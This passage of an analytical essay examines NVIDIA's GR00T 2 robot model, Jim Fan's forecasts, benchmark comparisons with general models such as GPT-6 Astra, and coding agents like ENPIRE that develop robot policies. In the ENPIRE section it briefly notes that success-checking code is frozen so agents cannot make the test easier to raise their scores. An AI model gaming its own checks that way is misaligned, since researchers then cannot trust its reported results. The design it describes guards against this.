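Some of GR00T 2's results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of this view. With the Sharpa hands, it installed memory modules for NVIDIA's GB300 systems in 85% of attempts. A person doing this job would feel the module slide into place. After further training by reinforcement learning, its success rates on three precise insertion tasks reached 88–96%.

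But GR00T 2 did not learn these skills from video alone. Teleoperation and reinforcement learning both give a model data from a robot's own contact with objects. Even without touch sensors, this data can contain some information about force, because a finger that meets resistance stops short of its commanded position. 智东西's *机器人开始自己学技能，AI帮忙搞研发！具身智能迎来新拐点* (2026) describes Sharpa's Wave hand, part of NVIDIA's reference humanoid, as a tactile hand. If NVIDIA used the Wave here, the robot may have had some of the information Brooks considers essential.

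Brooks therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about how much delicate work robots could soon do, but he may still be right that video alone can't teach it. 易 lists touch feedback and control of contact force among the problems that still need a lot of engineering. Finding a coin in a bag, where a camera can't help, would be a harder test for a robot.

### Fan's forecasts and the factory floor

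Fan told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that he expected a breakthrough in robot foundation models within two to three years. He didn't specify what would count as one, but GR00T 2, which came out within that period, is a reasonable candidate because it can learn a short task from five demonstrations.

Earlier in 2026, before the release of GR00T 2, Fan said in Paris that robotics was "like LLMs in 2020", according to Humanoid Guide. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 that year. It could pick up many tasks from a few examples but was unreliable, and ChatGPT was more than two years away. The comparison fits GR00T 2 fairly well, except that GPT-3 used examples in its prompt and needed no fine-tuning. But that same week Fan also called world action models the "GPT-2 moment" for robotics, which would put the field in 2019 rather than 2020.

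China produced more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and is expected to produce over 100,000 in the full year, according to government figures cited by 智东西. It is less clear how many of them do useful work. According to the same article, robots from the Chinese company Kepler succeed at least 93% of the time at typical handling and assembly tasks, and at least 95% of the time at loading and unloading machine tools. At a 5% failure rate, a robot that loads one part every two minutes would need someone to step in about every 40 minutes.

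NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) describes deployments of Agility Robotics' Digit at the logistics company GXO and the industrial supplier Schaeffler. These deployments predate GR00T 2, and Agility trained Digit's control model in simulation, so they are evidence of demand for humanoids, not of GR00T 2's abilities. Docca reports that Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing, Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses, and Nexuni is testing it on laundry. 易 concludes that GR00T 2 has not yet been shown to run reliably for long periods in complex industrial settings.

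Robots are much harder to make reliable on longer jobs. Fan's team is working on tasks that last three to five minutes or more, in which a robot moves around and handles objects over more than 20 steps. He said errors can build up at every step, 智东西 reports. If a robot had a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, and no way to recover from a mistake, it would finish the job only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish about 82% of the time.

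## Do robots still need a foundation model of their own?

Fan presented GR00T 2 at CoRL in Austin on 9 November 2026, opening with a joke that winter was coming for robot researchers. General reasoning models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now control robots directly, which raised the question of why anyone should build a separate model for them. By the end of the keynote, 易 reports, he was announcing summer instead. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, another general model that can operate robots.

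### From giving orders to moving the arm

Before Astra, language models mostly worked with robots by breaking a request into instructions, and a separate policy trained on robot data then moved the arm. According to 钛媒体's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*, Astra drew so much attention because it began to control the robot's movements itself.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The following week, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI robotics employee Thijs Simonian connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. Astra reviewed camera footage of each attempt before making the next, and after five rounds the painting was surprisingly good.

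A video like this doesn't show how often the method works, so researchers turned to benchmarks. *RoboDojo* (2026) has 42 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms fixed to a table, in five categories: generalization, memory, precision, long-horizon and open-ended. It also has 18 real-world tasks, which the results below leave out. The overall result is the average of the five categories. According to *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), the benchmark reports a success rate, which counts only fully completed tasks, and a Score, which gives partial credit.

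*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) put Astra, which had no robot training, at the top of the RoboDojo leaderboard in September. The next table compares Astra's success rates with those of DM0.5, the best of the 40 robot policies on the public board.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 19.5% |
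| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra led because it was much better at unfamiliar scenes and open-ended requests. The robot policy did better in the other three categories, and its precision score was four times Astra's. These results seem to be a good argument for combining the two kinds of model. But GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had an average success rate of only 0.9%, so general models were improving very quickly.

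Two months later, Anthropic reported 64.9% for Fable 5.2 on the same 42 tasks, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for Astra. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are success rates or Scores. If they are success rates, Fable 5.2 must have improved on Astra's September results in precision, long-horizon tasks or both, because a model with Astra's results in those two categories would average about 62% even if it never failed in the other three. Anthropic also showed Fable 5.2 using real robots to handle a Rubik's cube, unscrew bottle caps and paint, but it gave no success rates.

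The other benchmark, RoboLab-120, tests whether a policy can follow a new instruction in a simulated scene it hasn't trained on. *RoboLab* (2026) groups the 120 tasks by whether they mainly require recognizing objects, understanding how objects relate to each other or carrying out a procedure. Tasks include putting butter on a raisin box and stacking blocks in order. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded 57.1% of the time on a standard budget and 69.2% with ten times as much, while the best VLA in the comparison succeeded 28.0% of the time. In an NVIDIA study from October, Astra reached 74.8% with an agent framework, software that lets a model call tools and see the results.

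### The cost of thinking for 18 seconds

In NVIDIA's study, Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per inference. This delay doesn't have to lower a benchmark score, because researchers can pause the simulation while the model runs. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes pausing it on both benchmarks, and *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes pausing it on RoboDojo.

A real robot's surroundings keep changing while its model computes. A cup that slips off a table 75 centimeters high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. GR00T 2 Turbo takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction, so it could make three before the cup landed, while Astra would not have finished its first.

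The difference is about 150-fold, although that somewhat exaggerates Astra's disadvantage because one of its decisions can cover a fairly large movement. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, for example, each call to the model set a new target position for a gripper. For a task like painting, where nothing moves unless the robot moves it, a delay only makes the job slower, though possibly much slower. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) normally allowed Astra up to 180 decisions per attempt on RoboLab, which would take about 56 minutes at 18.56 seconds each.

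General models will get faster. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes a mode that generates tokens up to eight times as fast as standard Astra. If standard Astra's token generation accounted for all of the 18.56 seconds, the new mode would cut the delay to about 2.3 seconds, which is still almost 19 times Turbo's. Better interfaces can also help. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* reports a 14% higher success rate for Astra with 65% fewer tokens. Speed is a good reason to have a separate robot model in 2026, but it may not be in later years.

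### Fan's reply

Fan answered that everything will become a skill. 智东西 reports that he wants motor skills that are easy to teach by demonstration and easy for a reasoning model to direct. He thinks frontier language models have made robotics easier to enter and raised the limit on what robots can do.

This gives skills a second role in his argument. In the 2023 talk, they were one measure of a single agent's breadth. Now another model can also call them, much as GPT-4 called Voyager's saved programs. According to 网易's *英伟达机器人开源撞上Fable 5.2发布！Jim Fan：不是寒冬是夏天* (2026), Fan presented GR00T 2 as a "System 1" model, after psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking. The model is quick enough to react and small enough to run locally.

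The full system works in layers:

1. A reasoning model, such as Astra, looks at the scene, plans the job and requests a skill through an interface called the WAM API. In Fan's trash-sorting example, Astra worked out what the items were and what the task required, then gave GR00T 2 visual guidance.
2. GR00T 2 turns the request, the camera images and the robot's state into a sequence of movements.
3. On a humanoid, a faster whole-body controller carries out those movements by driving the joints.
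4. The reasoning model checks the result. If the robot has dropped a part, for instance, the model calls another tool to recover and then continues the job.

Astra can also intervene while a robot is performing a skill. In a chemistry demonstration, Astra monitored the robot and used a tool called WAM Edit to correct it when necessary.

NVIDIA tested the system by having the robot try to assemble three kinds of toy, 100 times each. The robot succeeded 97 or 98 times for each kind with the upper layer, and 71 to 84 times with GR00T 2 alone.

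Checking matters even more on longer jobs. A robot with a 95% chance of success per step would finish a 20-step job about 36% of the time. If a reasoning model caught every failure and the robot could retry each failed step once, it would finish about 95% of the time. Real checks will miss some failures, and a robot can't retry a step after breaking the part.

The toy test shows that a robot model benefits from a reasoning model, but Fan's question about winter was whether a reasoning model benefits from a robot model. To answer it, NVIDIA would also have to test Astra assembling the toys without GR00T 2.

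*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* made this kind of comparison on five RoboLab tasks, with five attempts at each. Astra succeeded in all 25 attempts when it controlled the robot directly, and in 22 when it worked with a learned policy. The best of three specialized models succeeded in four. The rules allowed Astra repeat attempts, and a difference of three in 25 is too small to show that the learned policy hurt performance. The result is still awkward for Fan's reply, because Astra did no better with the learned policy. The case for a separate robot model therefore rests mainly on speed and on delicate work with real hardware, which these simulated tasks hardly test.

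Google DeepMind divides the work in the same way as NVIDIA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system in which a reasoning model acts as the agent and separate models produce the movements.

### Coding agents that run the experiments

A general model can also help a robot without controlling it, by doing the work of a robotics researcher. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents eight two-armed robots on which to develop policies for delicate tasks. Fan and Zhu were among the project's advisers. ENPIRE's agents learn from trials on real robots, whereas Eureka had used a language model to improve rewards in simulation.

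In the first stage, people record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts, and an agent uses the recordings to write code that recognizes success. When the task is inserting a pin into a hole, the code combines the camera image, the height of the gripper and an estimate of force. Agents also write routines that put the objects back after each attempt, and the system sets limits on where the robot can move. People assess this code and the agents refine it. After that the agents can't change it, which stops them from raising their success rate by making the test easier.

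The second stage needs no people. Each agent has its own robot and a copy of the training code. The agent reads research papers, proposes a change, tries it on the robot and studies the recordings before proposing another. The agents share their code and copy changes that have worked for others.

ENPIRE reached 99% success on real tasks that included putting pins into 4-millimeter holes and cutting a zip tie, but it counted a task as a success if the robot managed it within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on 44% of them would also reach 99% success by this measure. ENPIRE's tries aren't independent, since the policy can respond to its previous failure. Xiao and colleagues argue that this kind of recovery is a large part of being reliable.

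More robots made the research faster but less efficient. Going from one robot to eight cut the time needed to learn Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, from about five hours to two. But each robot spent more of its time idle because the agents had more of each other's work to read, and token costs rose faster than the number of robots.

Coding agents also had serious trouble with real robots. Three agents, built on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, solved Push-T in simulation by writing control rules, but two of them failed with a real robot. These models are older than Astra, so newer ones may do better.

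ENPIRE improves robots, but it doesn't improve the agents that do the research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a policy doesn't get better at editing a training script when it gets better at grasping, but an AI that writes better code may be able to speed up its own development. ENPIRE therefore depends on general models to progress. It usually produces a policy for one task.

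ASPIRE, the NVIDIA framework that supplied a recovery program in the toy demonstrations, also depends on general models. It has an agent write a robot's control program, trace the cause of each failure, fix the code and save what works in a skill library. Fan's team put OpenAI's Astra into ASPIRE the day the model was released. Overnight, the system reached 99% on the 80 tasks of LIBERO-Pro and 100% on small selections from two other benchmarks, according to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026). Fan called it a "0 to 1" tsunami for robotics.

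### One model or several?

A system of two or three models is still a foundation agent if "one model" was only Fan's way of reaching his aim, but not if it was part of the aim.

If the aim was an agent with many skills, bodies and worlds, a layered system can still meet it. Fan's formula specifies the policy's inputs and outputs, but not the number of networks between them. He was already considering a pair of models in 2024, and GR00T N1 had a slow module and a fast one. NVIDIA GEAR's research agenda includes language models for planning and reasoning alongside its robot models.

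But Fan also predicted that a single network would become general by learning to act in many worlds, and that every agent would be a different prompt to it. In the layered system, much of the breadth comes from Astra, which OpenAI built for general use. NVIDIA trained the two modules of GR00T N1 together, so mistakes in movement could affect how the slow module processed images. NVIDIA can't do that with a model it reaches through another company's API.

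Calling the layered system a foundation agent would also make the term very loose. A reasoning model that called GR00T 2 for robots, NitroGen for video games and AlphaGo for Go would qualify too. Such a system might be very useful, but it wouldn't show whether one network can learn to do all three, which was the interesting part of the thesis. Fan seems to have kept his aim but given up, at least for now, his claim about how to reach it.

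OpenAI may now be closer than NVIDIA to Fan's original idea. On 13 November, four days after his keynote, Fortune reported that OpenAI had closed its separate robotics research team and moved the researchers into its core model team. OpenAI confirmed the change and said that robotics remained a long-term goal. Companies reorganize for many reasons, but the move suggests that OpenAI expects controlling a body to become one more ability of a general model.

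Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* gives a reason to take that bet seriously. He argues that robot learning will follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation training and then reinforcement learning in simulation. If developers train robot and language models in much the same way, speed is the main reason left to keep them separate.

In that case, robots might still need a small, fast model of their own, but developers could distill it from a general model instead of building it separately. That would fit Zhu's account of specialized generalists, with a general reasoning model as their shared starting point.
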